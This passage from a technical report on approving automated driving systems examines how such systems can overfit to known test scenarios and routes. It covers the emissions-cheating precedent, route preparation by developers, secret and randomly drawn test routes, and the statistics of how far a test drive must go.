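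The changes to roadworks are stronger evidence of overfitting because they leave the driving task almost the same. TransFuser++, a model that uses a camera and lidar, scored 33 out of 100 on the standard roadworks and zero without the main warning sign. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to zero when the cones were removed, even though it still received the exact position of the remaining obstacle. By contrast, in scenarios that required the car to slow down or stop for an unfamiliar-looking object, the four strongest models lost only 7.2% on average. Overfitting in one kind of scenario is therefore weak evidence of how severe it is in another.

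Other researchers varied the locations instead of the scenarios, training a model with and without data from the test locations and comparing the scores. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) did this for NAVSIM in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, after finding that 89.6% of its test scenes lay within 4 metres of a training scene. They redrew the boundaries between training and test data and compared both versions of each model on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen. The benchmarks in this table use different scores, so figures are comparable only within a row.

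| Source | Model | Places left out of training | Score with them | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerstenecker and colleagues | PlanT 2.0 | CARLA Town 13 | 28.6 | 13.4 |
| Löwens and colleagues | DrivoR | CARLA Towns 11 and 13 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| Löwens and colleagues | DrivoR | Pittsburgh | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| Poh and colleagues | DiffusionDrive | NAVSIM test areas | 87.5 | 81.4 |
| Poh and colleagues | DrivoR | NAVSIM test areas | 93.2 | 89.7 |
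| Poh and colleagues | Ego-MLP (no sensors) | NAVSIM test areas | 64.3 | 62.8 |

Löwens and colleagues concluded that memorised places were unlikely to be the main reason for DrivoR's scores, while Poh and colleagues found that memory raised the scores of every model with sensors, including DrivoR. Differences in test material may partly explain this conflict. In the Pittsburgh experiment, Löwens and colleagues used a version of NAVSIM that adds artificial views from positions the recording car never occupied. Poh and colleagues used only recorded scenes, in which a model may recognise views almost identical to those in its training data.

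Poh and colleagues have the stronger evidence for recorded scenes. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where a training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, but only 0.7 points elsewhere. If the new training data had just been worse, the loss should have appeared everywhere. Ego-MLP, which cannot recognise a place, lost only 1.5 points overall. Poh and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether the effect persists with artificial views.

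The steep fall of PlanT 2.0 is harder to interpret. Town 13 supplied almost 40% of the model's training data, and the researchers replaced that share with repeated data from other towns. The training data therefore lost variety as well as examples from Town 13, and Gerstenecker and colleagues say that either loss could explain the fall.

Moving to another city can also change the task. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that a model trained only in Boston had a collision rate of 0.01% there and between 0.10% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore. Traffic in Singapore drives on the left, so those collisions count towards the performance gap only if the ODD includes driving on the left.

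None of these figures is an estimate for a commercial ADS, which may have far more varied training data and separate safety software. But they show that a system can score well on known scenarios and still do much worse on changed ones, and that the size of the drop depends heavily on what the tester changes.

### Diesel emissions as a precedent

Vehicle regulators met a similar problem with the laboratory emissions tests mentioned earlier. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported the results of driving three diesel cars on American roads with portable measuring equipment. Two of the cars emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although they met the limit in the laboratory. The following year, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software that recognised the laboratory test and reduced emissions properly only during the test. The EU made an on-road emissions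 test compulsory for new types of car in 2017.

The precedent supports one part of the case for a real-world test drive. The researchers found the problem by comparing measurements of the same cars under known and unfamiliar conditions, and the same kind of comparison reveals a performance gap. A stricter laboratory limit would not have exposed software that behaved differently outside the laboratory.

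But a car emits exhaust for as long as its engine runs, so an instrument that takes one reading per second collects 5,400 useful readings in 90 minutes. Dangerous driving errors are rare, and the imaginary ADS described earlier was expected to fail less than once in a drive with 200 cut-ins. A test drive could therefore be inconclusive even if an emissions test of the same length gave a clear result.

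Someone who examined Volkswagen's code could in principle discover its instructions to detect a test, but an overfitted ADS needs no such instructions. It runs the same way on the track and on the road, and merely works better in the situations it was tuned to.

The analogy is closer for behaviour that an examiner can measure continuously, such as following distance, lane position and braking force. If an ADS keeps a two-second gap on the track but often only a one-second gap in similar traffic on the road, an hour of driving may reveal the difference. For rare failures, the assessor depends much more on knowing how the developer prepared.

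### What to ask the developer

An assessor should put these questions before choosing any tests, and should ask for records as well as answers:

1. Which of the approval scenarios has the system already driven, in simulation or on a track, and with which speeds, distances and timings? How many software versions did the team try on them?
2. What did the team change after each failure, and in which other situations did it check that the change worked?
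3. Which dummies, target vehicles, roadworks equipment and proving grounds did the team use? Do recordings of them appear in the training data?
4. What controlled the other road users in the simulator, and how do the results change when something else controls them?
5. Which score did the team use to choose between versions, and did that score include results from the approval scenarios? What does a system score if it cannot see the traffic?
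6. How will the test car differ from the car on sale, including its map and software settings?
7. Which training data and ready-made models came from suppliers, and what do the suppliers know about their contents?
8. Which scenarios did the team keep out of development? Who had access to them, and how often has anyone run them?

The seventh question may have no complete answer. Fail2Drive forbids entrants from training on its routes, scenario descriptions or new objects, but allows models trained on large general collections of images and text. Gerstenecker and colleagues consider it impractical to trace everything in such collections. An authority could similarly prohibit any use of the exact scenarios in its own tests and require the developer to declare what else it used.

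The assessor uses the developer's answers to decide which results count as "known" in the performance gap and which situations could still count as new. If records for a scenario are missing, the assessor should treat it as known.

The assessor should also check what the developer means by "separate" data. NAVSIM's training and test sets had no scenes in common, but nine out of ten test scenes were within a car's length of a location in the training set.

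## Choosing roads and conditions the developer has not prepared for

A public road is a new test only if the developer has not prepared the ADS for it. A developer can map the road, do practice drives on it and correct the software after each mistake, just as on a test track. The traffic changes from day to day, but the junctions, signs and bends stay the same.

DiffusionDrive, one of the research models that Poh and colleagues tested, maps its surroundings as it plans. After training on the usual data, which covers most of the test locations, it mapped road hidden from its sensors almost as accurately as road in full view. When the team removed those locations from the training data, accuracy fell by 18% for visible road and 27% for hidden road. The share of scenes in which the model scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, but its average score in the other scenes fell by only 1.4 points. Most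 of its driving in unfamiliar places therefore looked normal, and an examiner who judged it by general smoothness could have missed the drop in performance.

### Two reported cases of route preparation

The best-known allegations of route preparation concern Tesla. Both involve driver assistance, and neither involves an approval test.

In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car that, according to its caption, was driving itself. *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report published by KSL, describes later testimony about the filming by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He said the car used 3D mapping on a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. He also said that drivers took control during test runs, and that a car hit a fence while the team was trying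 to show that it could park itself. According to Elluswamy, the video was meant to portray what Tesla could build into the system, not what customers could use in 2016.

Viewers saw one successful run and knew nothing about the earlier ones. An examiner who watches a single clean drive is in the same position unless the developer has to disclose how often its cars have already driven that route.

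The second case involves routes used by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and by customers. Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself and influencers* (2024) summarises a Business Insider investigation based on accounts from more than a dozen current and former employees, all but one of them anonymous. They said that the people who label video clips for training gave special attention to clips from Musk's cars and from "VIP" drivers such as YouTubers. Several said they had worked specifically on routes around Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter sites. One former employee felt that the work was meant to misrepresent Autopilot by making Musk's car better.

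Some employees defended the practice, saying that these drivers push the system to its limits, which makes their clips useful for training. Electrek accepts that Musk also acts as a tester, but argues that the resulting videos do not represent an average customer's experience. It reports no reply from Tesla. The allegation is about how Tesla set its priorities, and Electrek gives no measurements comparing the favoured routes with similar ones, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

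The second case matters more to an assessor. A developer may never have sent a test car down a street but still have thousands of clips of it from customers.

### Who picks the route and when the developer learns it

The person who picks the roads should be independent of the developer. *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) divides the work between an applicant, an independent assessor and the authority that makes the decision. The applicant proposes tests that cover the ODD, and the assessor checks whether any are missing. The applicant then runs most of the tests, largely in simulation, and the assessor repeats a selection with the real car.

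These spot checks can expose an applicant who reports false results, but they are poor at detecting overfitting because the applicant has usually run the same tests already. To test on an unseen route, an assessor has to choose roads that the applicant did not propose, which UN Regulation 157 allows the authority to do.

The assessor still needs a precise description of the ODD from the developer, including its geographical limits. The developer should also provide a full record of where it has collected data, including through customers' cars, mapping vehicles and suppliers. The assessor should ask for the whole record because asking about particular streets would reveal the test route.

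The assessor must then decide how far a road has to be from that record to count as new. Poh and colleagues measured overlap within 4 metres. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), a study of models that map the road from sensor data, used 5 metres. It found that over 80% of the validation and test samples in one common dataset lay within that distance of a training sample. Some models lost more than 45 points of mapping accuracy, on a scale of 100, when the researchers separated the training locations from the validation and test locations. *MapLightning* (2026) uses the separated version by default. For a test drive, 5 metres is too short a threshold because a car's cameras see much further. Excluding the whole street or junction is safer.

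How early the assessor can reveal the route depends on what the developer could do with it. With a few days' notice, the developer can send cars along the route, and with a few weeks' notice, it may be able to retrain the software. The safety driver needs to know about unusual hazards, but does not need the full route a week ahead. The assessor can brief the driver on the morning of the drive and enter one destination at a time.

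Choosing unprepared roads is harder if the ADS needs a detailed map. If the map covers the whole ODD, the assessor can choose roads anywhere in it. Otherwise, the developer will need to know the area in advance. The assessor could then allow a mapping run, on condition that the developer does not use the recordings to change how the car drives.

### Fixing the software before choosing the roads

The developer should hand over the final software and map before anyone chooses the route. If the route is chosen first, even a secret one could leak while the developer can still change the car. A leak after the handover is much less useful to the developer.

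To check that no files have changed, the assessor can record a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code computed from its contents, and compute the hashes again before and after the drive. If anyone edits a file, its hash changes. The European Commission also provides for a software identification number for fully automated vehicles. However, the manufacturer defines this number, and the definition mentions only software relevant to the approval, so the map needs its own record.

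If customers' cars will receive live warnings about roadworks, the test car should receive them too, and the assessor should log each one. The developer must be free to correct a dangerous fault it discovers after the draw. If it does, the assessor records the new version and draws new roads.

A few research systems change while they drive. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* describes a method that adjusts a model during use. The method reduced the collision rate of a model trained in Boston from 0.45% to 0.25% in one Singapore district, but only from 0.51% to 0.47% in another. The assessor should save such a system's state before and after every session, because a good result in a later session could come from what the system learned in earlier ones.

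### Fixed route, secret route or random draw

An authority can send every car along the same published route, keep a route secret, or draw roads at random from the ODD.

| | Fixed route | Secret route | Random draw from the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | High for the roads, although traffic varies | High while the examiner keeps the same route | Low for the roads, but another examiner can repeat the procedure |
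| Fairness | All cars face the same roads, but later applicants can learn from earlier drives | Depends on the examiner's judgement | The same rules for all, although chance gives some cars harder roads |
| Resistance to tuning | Low | High at first, lower after each drive | High if the developer hands over the software first |

A route stays secret from a developer for only one drive, because the test car records everything it passes. If the car fails and the developer returns six months later, the same roads are no longer a new test. Examiners' habits can also make routes predictable, since a developer that follows several approvals may notice that every route starts near the same office and includes the same roundabout.

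A random draw avoids both problems, but developers may suspect that the authority kept drawing until it found difficult roads. The authority can guard against this by publishing the rules in advance and storing the list of eligible roads and the random numbers. It can also keep a short fixed loop for comparing software versions, as long as the loop does not count as evidence against overfitting.

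*Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), from the French transport directorate DGITM, recommends a similar approach for scenarios. The regulator lists broad families of situations, and the manufacturer justifies the most severe cases that its system must handle. A random choice then determines the specific tests within those limits. At a DGITM seminar in September 2024, participants thought of scenarios that existing lists did not contain. This is a good reason to draw roads at random instead of working through a checklist of road features, since a random street may have a feature that nobody listed.

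DGITM expects a system that responds safely to the most extreme case in a family of scenarios to respond safely to the milder ones. That is reasonable if the system has learned the general task, but a developer could have tuned an overfitted system specifically to the extreme cases. The draw should therefore include ordinary roads and moderate situations as well as the hardest ones.

### A worked example of a stratified draw

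A simple random draw could miss rare conditions. A stratified draw divides the ODD into groups, or strata, and takes a set number of roads from each. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* did this when it divided its data by location, keeping a similar mix of residential, commercial and industrial areas, weather and times of day in each part.

Suppose the operational design domain of an automated driving system covers all streets in one city, by day and by night. The authority has 20 hours for test drives, which may or may not be enough, and splits them into 40 half-hour blocks. It uses traffic data to estimate how much of the system's future driving will fall into each stratum of roads and conditions.

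| Stratum | Share of expected driving | Blocks in strict proportion | Blocks in the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main roads, day | 45% | 18 | 12 |
| Main roads, night | 15% | 6 | 6 |
| Residential streets, day | 20% | 8 | 8 |
| Residential streets, night | 5% | 2 | 4 |
| Industrial areas, day | 12% | 5 | 6 |
| Industrial areas, night | 3% | 1 | 4 |

If blocks were allocated strictly by share of driving, industrial areas at night would get only one, and a single quiet half-hour could determine the result. The authority therefore gives every stratum four blocks and distributes the remaining 16 in even numbers, roughly by share of driving.

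Each stratum has an even number of blocks, so the authority can test directly for route preparation. Half of the blocks use streets that appear in the developer's records, and half use streets that do not. The authority matches the two halves by speed limit, number of lanes and traffic, because developers may have started with the busiest streets. It then numbers the eligible streets and uses a computer to draw from them.

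The authority cannot schedule rain, so it reserves some blocks in advance for the first wet days. If it chose the number of wet blocks after seeing how the car drove in the dry, it could be tempted to add or drop some to suit the result.

Suppose the examiner counts unnecessary braking. The car does it 12 times in the two hours on residential streets at night, and 18 times in the other 18 hours. The plain average is 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 times an hour, but this exaggerates the problem in everyday use, because the draw contains more night driving on residential streets than the service will. The weighted average corrects for that:

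0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.25 times an hour

The rate of 6 an hour on residential streets at night is useful on its own, because results for each stratum make it possible to limit approval to certain conditions. De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest, for example, that a vehicle that fails only in low light could still be approved for use between sunrise and sunset.

Suppose that 11 of the 30 events happened on familiar streets and 19 on new ones. Each half lasted 10 hours, so the performance gap is 1.9 − 1.1 = 0.8 events an hour. If familiarity made no difference and the events were independent, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 20% of the time. The gap could therefore reflect either overfitting to particular streets or chance. The authority has reason to test further, but not yet to refuse approval.

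### Systems approved for one area or route

When EU approval covers only a predefined area or route, the developer can legitimately prepare for it in detail, for example by mapping every kerb and adjusting the car's speed for one awkward junction. A test drive in another town would show little about the service the authority has to approve.

Even within the area, a system can perform worse in conditions that the ODD includes but the developer did not use for tuning. Suppose a developer tunes a shuttle on a fixed route on weekdays in July and August. When the schools reopen in September, parents park along one side of the street. The shuttle failed in 1% of its passes around parked cars in summer, but now fails in 6%. If the cars leave as much room as they did in summer, the 5-percentage-point gap is evidence of overfitting to the school holidays.

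A change in traffic patterns can cause the same problem even if the number of vehicles stays the same. The shuttle may have learned that drivers from a side road always give way, because most of them are commuters who know the junction. On the day of a football match, visitors pull out in front of it. The change of drivers would matter much less if the developer had tuned the system to judge whether each car was slowing down.

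The clearest case is a memorised road layout, which helps for as long as the road stays the same. If the city moves a bus stop or repaints a lane, the memorised layout can cause errors. A shuttle that steers for the old lane when the new markings are plainly visible is overfitted to the old layout. If it instead detects the conflict and stops safely, it is less useful than the operator would like, but it has not made the same mistake.

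On a fixed route, the assessor can keep the date secret instead of the roads. After the developer has handed over the software, the assessor can draw dates from a calendar that includes market days, school terms, matches and planned roadworks. The city will have most of this information. The ODD must include these conditions. If the manufacturer has excluded match days, the authority should check that the service stops on those days.

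An extension to the route needs new evidence. If the operator wants to add 2 kilometres, the assessor could test the car on them once, with a safety driver, before the developer starts preparing for them. A poor result would show how much the car's performance depends on route-specific preparation, and therefore how carefully the authority should check the original route each time its layout changes. It would not invalidate the approval for the original route, because the developer never claimed that the car could drive elsewhere unprepared.

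### Results from cities and countries new to a system

Research models can score much lower in an unfamiliar city. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data, DiffusionDrive and another model each lost about 11 points out of 100 on recorded scenes from Pittsburgh, but less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP, which receives no sensor data, also lost 3.3 points, so memory of the streets probably does not explain the whole drop. Löwens and colleagues, whose Pittsburgh test included artificial views, found no such loss.

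A developer can reduce such losses without recording anyone driving in the new city. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes simulated drivers that moved from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh. The researchers adapted them using a reward for good driving, with no examples from human drivers in either new city, and the adapted versions did substantially better than the original. An assessor should therefore count a street as familiar if the developer has rebuilt it in simulation, even if none of the developer's cars has been there.

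Waymo has published the most relevant data of any commercial service, but it prepares its cars for each new city. Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* reports that people first drive the routes manually and map every street in detail. In Sacramento, Waymo began by driving a fleet of cars manually (Waymo, 2026). It had already visited Boston in 2025 before returning to prepare a service there, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Entering Boston & Sacramento* (2026). As driverless trips approached in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, Waymo planned to offer rides to employees before the public (Waymo, 2026).

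Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes how the company compares the system's driving in a new city with a "proven baseline", looks for local peculiarities and refines the software where necessary. Waymo says that fewer peculiarities appear with each city. If this is true, it is good evidence that the system generalises, but the post does not give the number of peculiarities, the baseline value or the local mileage.

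The figures Waymo does publish come from driverless service, after this preparation. They count crashes in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of fault.

| City | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
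| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's results are not noticeably worse in Austin and Atlanta, where it has driven least. However, the Atlanta rate is based on only about seven crashes, and the human benchmark varies more than threefold between cities. Differences that large could easily hide a small loss of performance in a newer city.

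An independent study found a similar overall result but ranked the cities differently. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared mandatory federal reports of Waymo's crashes with police records of human crashes. Across four cities, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, per mile, than human drivers did, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though IIHS cautions that the sample there was small.

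San Francisco therefore has the smallest reduction of the three larger cities in the IIHS study and the largest in Waymo's table. The two sources count different crashes, and Waymo adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Because the order of the cities depends so much on the method, readers cannot infer from it where Waymo prepared best.

These results support the claim that Waymo can prepare its system for a new American city and then operate it there with fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. They don't show how the system drives on streets it has never encountered, because Waymo maps the streets first and decides when the car is ready. To find out, an authority could ask for the results of the first supervised week in each city, before any local refinement, along with the software version and the number of times the safety driver took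 over. If those results improved from one city to the next on streets of similar difficulty, they would support the company's claim about local peculiarities much better than crash rates from the finished service do.

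## Deciding how far to drive

The 20 hours of driving assumed in the city example amount to 500 km at an average of 25 km/h. Whether that is enough depends on what the authority wants to conclude. A drive of that length will almost certainly expose a system that makes a serious mistake every hour or two. It provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes, and it can reveal overfitting only in situations that the car encounters often.

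### What a drive without failures shows

Count as a failure any moment when the safety driver has to take over to prevent a collision. Assume that the system fails at a constant rate of r per kilometre and that the failures are independent, so that one does not make another more or less likely. The chance of driving n kilometres without a failure is then e^(−rn). To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean drive, set that chance to 5%:

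e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 2.996 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system drives a distance n without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a failure.

Driving 100 km without a failure therefore excludes only failure rates above about one per 33 km. Nobody would call a driver experienced if a passenger had to grab the wheel every 40 km, but an ADS with that failure rate would have an 8% chance of completing 100 km without a failure.

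The bound is inversely proportional to the distance driven. Suppose a lane keeping system completes the minimum hours under UN Regulation 157, with 5 hours in congestion at 35 km/h and 10 hours in free flow at 100 km/h, for a total of 1,175 km. If it does so without a failure, the drive excludes rates above about one failure per 390 km, or about one every four hours on a motorway.

A drive with one failure is still useful evidence, but the failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and a second failure raises it to 6.3/n. To support the same bound as 100 km without a failure, a drive has to be about 158 km long if it has one failure and 210 km long if it has two.

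### The distance needed for fatal crashes

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to deaths on the road. In 2013, 32,719 people died in crashes in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a separate trial that the vehicle survives with probability R. If it drives n miles without a failure, the confidence C that its reliability is at least R is:

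C = 1 − R^n, so n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

With C at 95% and R at 1 − 0.0000000109, n is 275 million miles, or about 440 million km. For rates this low, the formula gives the same answer as the 3/n rule. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the most favourable case, because it assumes nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to measure a vehicle's failure rate to within 20%, and to show that the rate is below the human one if it really is 20% lower. All figures in the table are for 95% confidence, and the last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

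| What the driving has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The vehicle's own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

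A precise measurement requires so much driving because the tester needs enough failures to count. An estimate to within 20% requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, and at the human rate a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before that many people died. If the vehicle were only 5% better than human drivers, showing the difference would require 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive such distances before putting a vehicle on sale. Their conclusion still holds for an approval test. Waymo's driverless miles in the five cities listed earlier add up to about 271 million, close to the lowest figure for deaths, but the company accumulated them while already in service.

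The calculation rests on several assumptions besides a constant rate and independent failures:

- The vehicle stays the same throughout, including its software.
- The human rate is known exactly. In fact it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many people never report minor crashes.
- The vehicle can drive wherever a person can. The 1.09 is an average for all roads and all motor vehicles, including lorries and motorcycles, so an ADS limited to motorways needs a different benchmark.
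- Each death is a separate failure, although one crash can kill several people. Fatal crashes are rarer than deaths, so a test based on crashes would take even longer.

Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a short post to a system safety mailing list, added another condition. Another subscriber had worked out from RAND's chart that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that they match the human crash rate. Thomas replied that this is true only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of driving conditions as the human drivers. A million miles on quiet, dry suburban roads would satisfy the formula but not meet this condition.

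The choice of 95% is also a convention. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. At that level, driving 100 km without a failure would exclude rates above one failure per 144 km, a much lower limit than at 95%. However, a system that fails on average once per 144 km would have a 50% chance of passing this test.

### What the authority already believes

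A more basic objection is that nobody judges a car by its mileage alone. *Driving to Safety* assumes no prior evidence that the vehicle is safe, whereas an authority has already read the manufacturer's documents and seen the track results. In December 2025, another contributor to the same mailing list argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the claims a developer could already make.

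Suppose the authority thinks there is a 90% chance that the system is good, with one failure per 10,000 km, and a 10% chance that it is bad, with one per 50 km. The good system would complete 100 km without a failure 99% of the time, and the bad one 13.5% of the time. After a clean drive, the chance that the system is bad is:

(0.10 × 0.135) ÷ (0.10 × 0.135 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 1.5%

The day's drive has reduced the authority's estimate of the probability that the system is bad from 10% to 1.5%. If the authority had started at 50%, the same drive would have reduced its estimate to 12%.

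This makes a short drive more useful than the 3/n bound suggests, but only for detecting gross faults. A system that kills one person per 150 million km and one that kills one per 50 million are almost equally likely to complete 100 km without incident, so such a drive should hardly change the authority's opinion of which rate is right. The contributor also warns that strong claims remain hard to prove. The calculation depends on the accuracy of the authority's initial estimate, which was too optimistic if it came from track tests to which the developer had tuned the system.

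### Counting encounters instead of kilometres

Distance helps to detect overfitting only because a longer drive contains more of the situations that the system may handle badly.

Suppose tight cut-ins occur at random, on average once per 500 km. The chance of meeting at least one in a 100 km drive is 1 − e^(−100/500), or 18%. About four out of five such drives would contain none, and a perfect result in those drives would be no evidence of how the system handles tight cut-ins. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one, the car has to drive about 1,500 km.

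One encounter is rarely enough. Suppose the system fails in 1% of tight cut-ins on the track and 10% of comparable ones on the road. In 30 encounters on the road, the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

1 − 0.90^30 ≈ 96%

It would be tempting to conclude that 30 encounters are sufficient. But a system with no performance gap, which fails in 1% of tight cut-ins everywhere, also has a fair chance of failing at least once:

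1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%

An examiner who treats any failure in the 30 encounters as proof of overfitting would wrongly label about a quarter of the systems that have no gap as overfitted. Requiring at least two failures lowers that share to about 4%, but it also lowers the chance of detecting the overfitted system to 82%. To detect it 95% of the time and still mislabel few systems that have no gap, the examiner needs 61 encounters and a threshold of three failures.

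Smaller gaps are harder to detect. For the system in the earlier example, which fails in 1% of known cut-ins and 6% of new ones, the examiner needs about 127 encounters and a threshold of four failures. This test flags the overfitted system 95% of the time and wrongly flags a system without a gap 4% of the time.

This assumes that the 1% failure rate on the track is accurate. It is accurate enough if it comes from 1,000 runs with 10 failures. But if the manufacturer reports 30 runs without a failure, the true failure rate on the track could be nearly 10%, by the same reasoning as for a clean drive. A 10% failure rate on the road would then be no evidence of a gap. The manufacturer would need about 300 clean runs to exclude a track failure rate above 1%, so the authority should ask for the number of runs as well as the percentage.

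### Common and rare situations

The number of encounters needed does not depend on how common a situation is, but the distance does.

| Average distance between encounters | Chance of at least one in 100 km | Distance for a 95% chance of at least one | Average distance for 30 encounters | Average distance for 127 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | Almost 100% | 15 km | 150 km | 635 km |
| 50 km | 86% | 150 km | 1,500 km | 6,350 km |
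| 500 km | 18% | 1,500 km | 15,000 km | 63,500 km |

The last two columns are averages, so about half of all drives of that length would contain fewer encounters than planned. To be 95% sure of at least 30 encounters, the authority should allow about a third more distance, or 200 km for the common situation and 20,000 km for the rare one.

In a city, a car might meet a pedestrian at a crossing every 5 km. The 500 km drive would then include about 100 such encounters, enough to detect a large gap and possibly a moderate one. A situation that occurs every 50 km would come up about ten times, and one that occurs every 500 km perhaps once. The authority can therefore use the drive to look for overfitting in how the system handles crossings, but not tight cut-ins.

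OICA's plan to keep critical scenarios on the track makes it harder to compare track and road results, but the plan may be less strict than it looked on Fontaine's slide. According to informal notes of a UN discussion published by GlobalAutoRegs, OICA explained that a normal traffic situation could be covered on the track, on the road and in simulation. An authority that wants to measure a gap between track and road performance should therefore stage some ordinary situations on the track, even though the system is likely to pass them.

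The authority can also shorten the distance by choosing roads where the situation is common. If merging vehicles appear every 50 km across the whole ODD but every 10 km on motorways with closely spaced entry lanes, 30 encounters take 300 km instead of 1,500. Choosing roads this way distorts the failure rate per kilometre, which the authority has to correct by weighting, as in the stratified draw. The failure rate per encounter needs no correction if the encounters are as difficult as those on other roads.

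Choosing ordinary roads carefully is unlikely to help enough with a situation that occurs once every 500 km. A fleet could cover 20,000 km, but one supervised car averaging 25 km/h would need 800 hours. The examiner has to stage such situations, with variations that the developer does not know in advance. The examiner can also learn more from each encounter by measuring the car's speed, gap and braking instead of waiting for a failure.

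### When encounters are not independent

Thirty encounters count as 30 tests only if their outcomes are independent. Suppose the car passes the same roadworks five times in an hour, in the same light. If it recognises the barriers the first time, it will probably recognise them on the next four passes, so those passes add little evidence.

Statisticians allow for this with a correction:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

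Here n is the number of encounters, m is the number in each group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). For 30 encounters in six groups of five and a ρ of 0.5, the effective number is 30 ÷ 3 = 10. The chance of seeing at least one failure from the system that fails in 10% of encounters then falls from 96% to roughly 65%.

Encounters can also come in clusters, for example during repair seasons or school terms. If roadworks occur once per 500 km on average, but always as five sites close together, the car reaches a cluster only once per 2,500 km. Its chance of meeting any roadworks in 100 km is then 4% instead of 18%. Spreading the drive over many short blocks, at different places and on different days, reduces both problems. An examiner who must return to the same site can count the whole session there as one encounter, which is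 slightly too strict but easy to defend.

### Software updates during testing

A drive without failures is evidence about the software version that was in the car. Suppose a developer tries ten versions, and each drives 300 km without a failure. Together, the 3,000 km rule out an average failure rate above one per 1,000 km. But the authority will approve just the tenth version, and its 300 km rule out only failure rates above one per 100 km.

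Whether the earlier kilometres still count depends on the change. If the developer corrected a fault in the parking function and can show that this code does not run on the motorway, repeating the motorway drive would be wasteful. But retraining the model that plans the car's path could change any part of its driving, so the safest course is to restart the count. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions later work that extends the reasoning about prior confidence to changes in the car or in how people use it.

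The authority could ask the developer to list the situations each change could affect. Only earlier encounters with situations not on the list would still count. The developer should make this list before the drive resumes, because afterwards it would have an incentive to keep the good results and declare the bad ones out of date.

### Repeating the drive until it passes

A developer that may repeat the drive as often as it likes will eventually pass, if only by luck, like the team that tried 20 software versions on the same 50 cut-ins. A system that fails once per 50 km has a 13.5% chance of a clean 100 km. If it gets five attempts, the chance of at least one clean drive is:

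1 − (1 − 0.135)^5 ≈ 52%

With ten attempts, the chance of at least one clean drive is 77%. The clean drive looks the same in the approval file whether it was the first attempt or the tenth.

The authority should therefore record every attempt, including those with other technical services and those the developer abandoned. If the software has not changed, it should total the kilometres and failures across all attempts. A system that passes on its fifth attempt would then have a record of at least four failures in at most 500 km.

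It is fairer to decide in advance how far a failure extends the drive. For example, the authority could pass a system that drives either 100 km without a failure or 158 km with one. Each option alone would have about a 5% chance of passing a system that averages one failure per 33 km. Offering both gives the system two chances and raises that figure closer to 8%, so an authority that wants to stay at 5% has to lengthen both drives slightly.

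### The driving-licence analogy

If an 18-year-old can get a driving licence after driving 20 km in traffic with an examiner, it may seem unreasonable to demand thousands of kilometres from an automated driving system.

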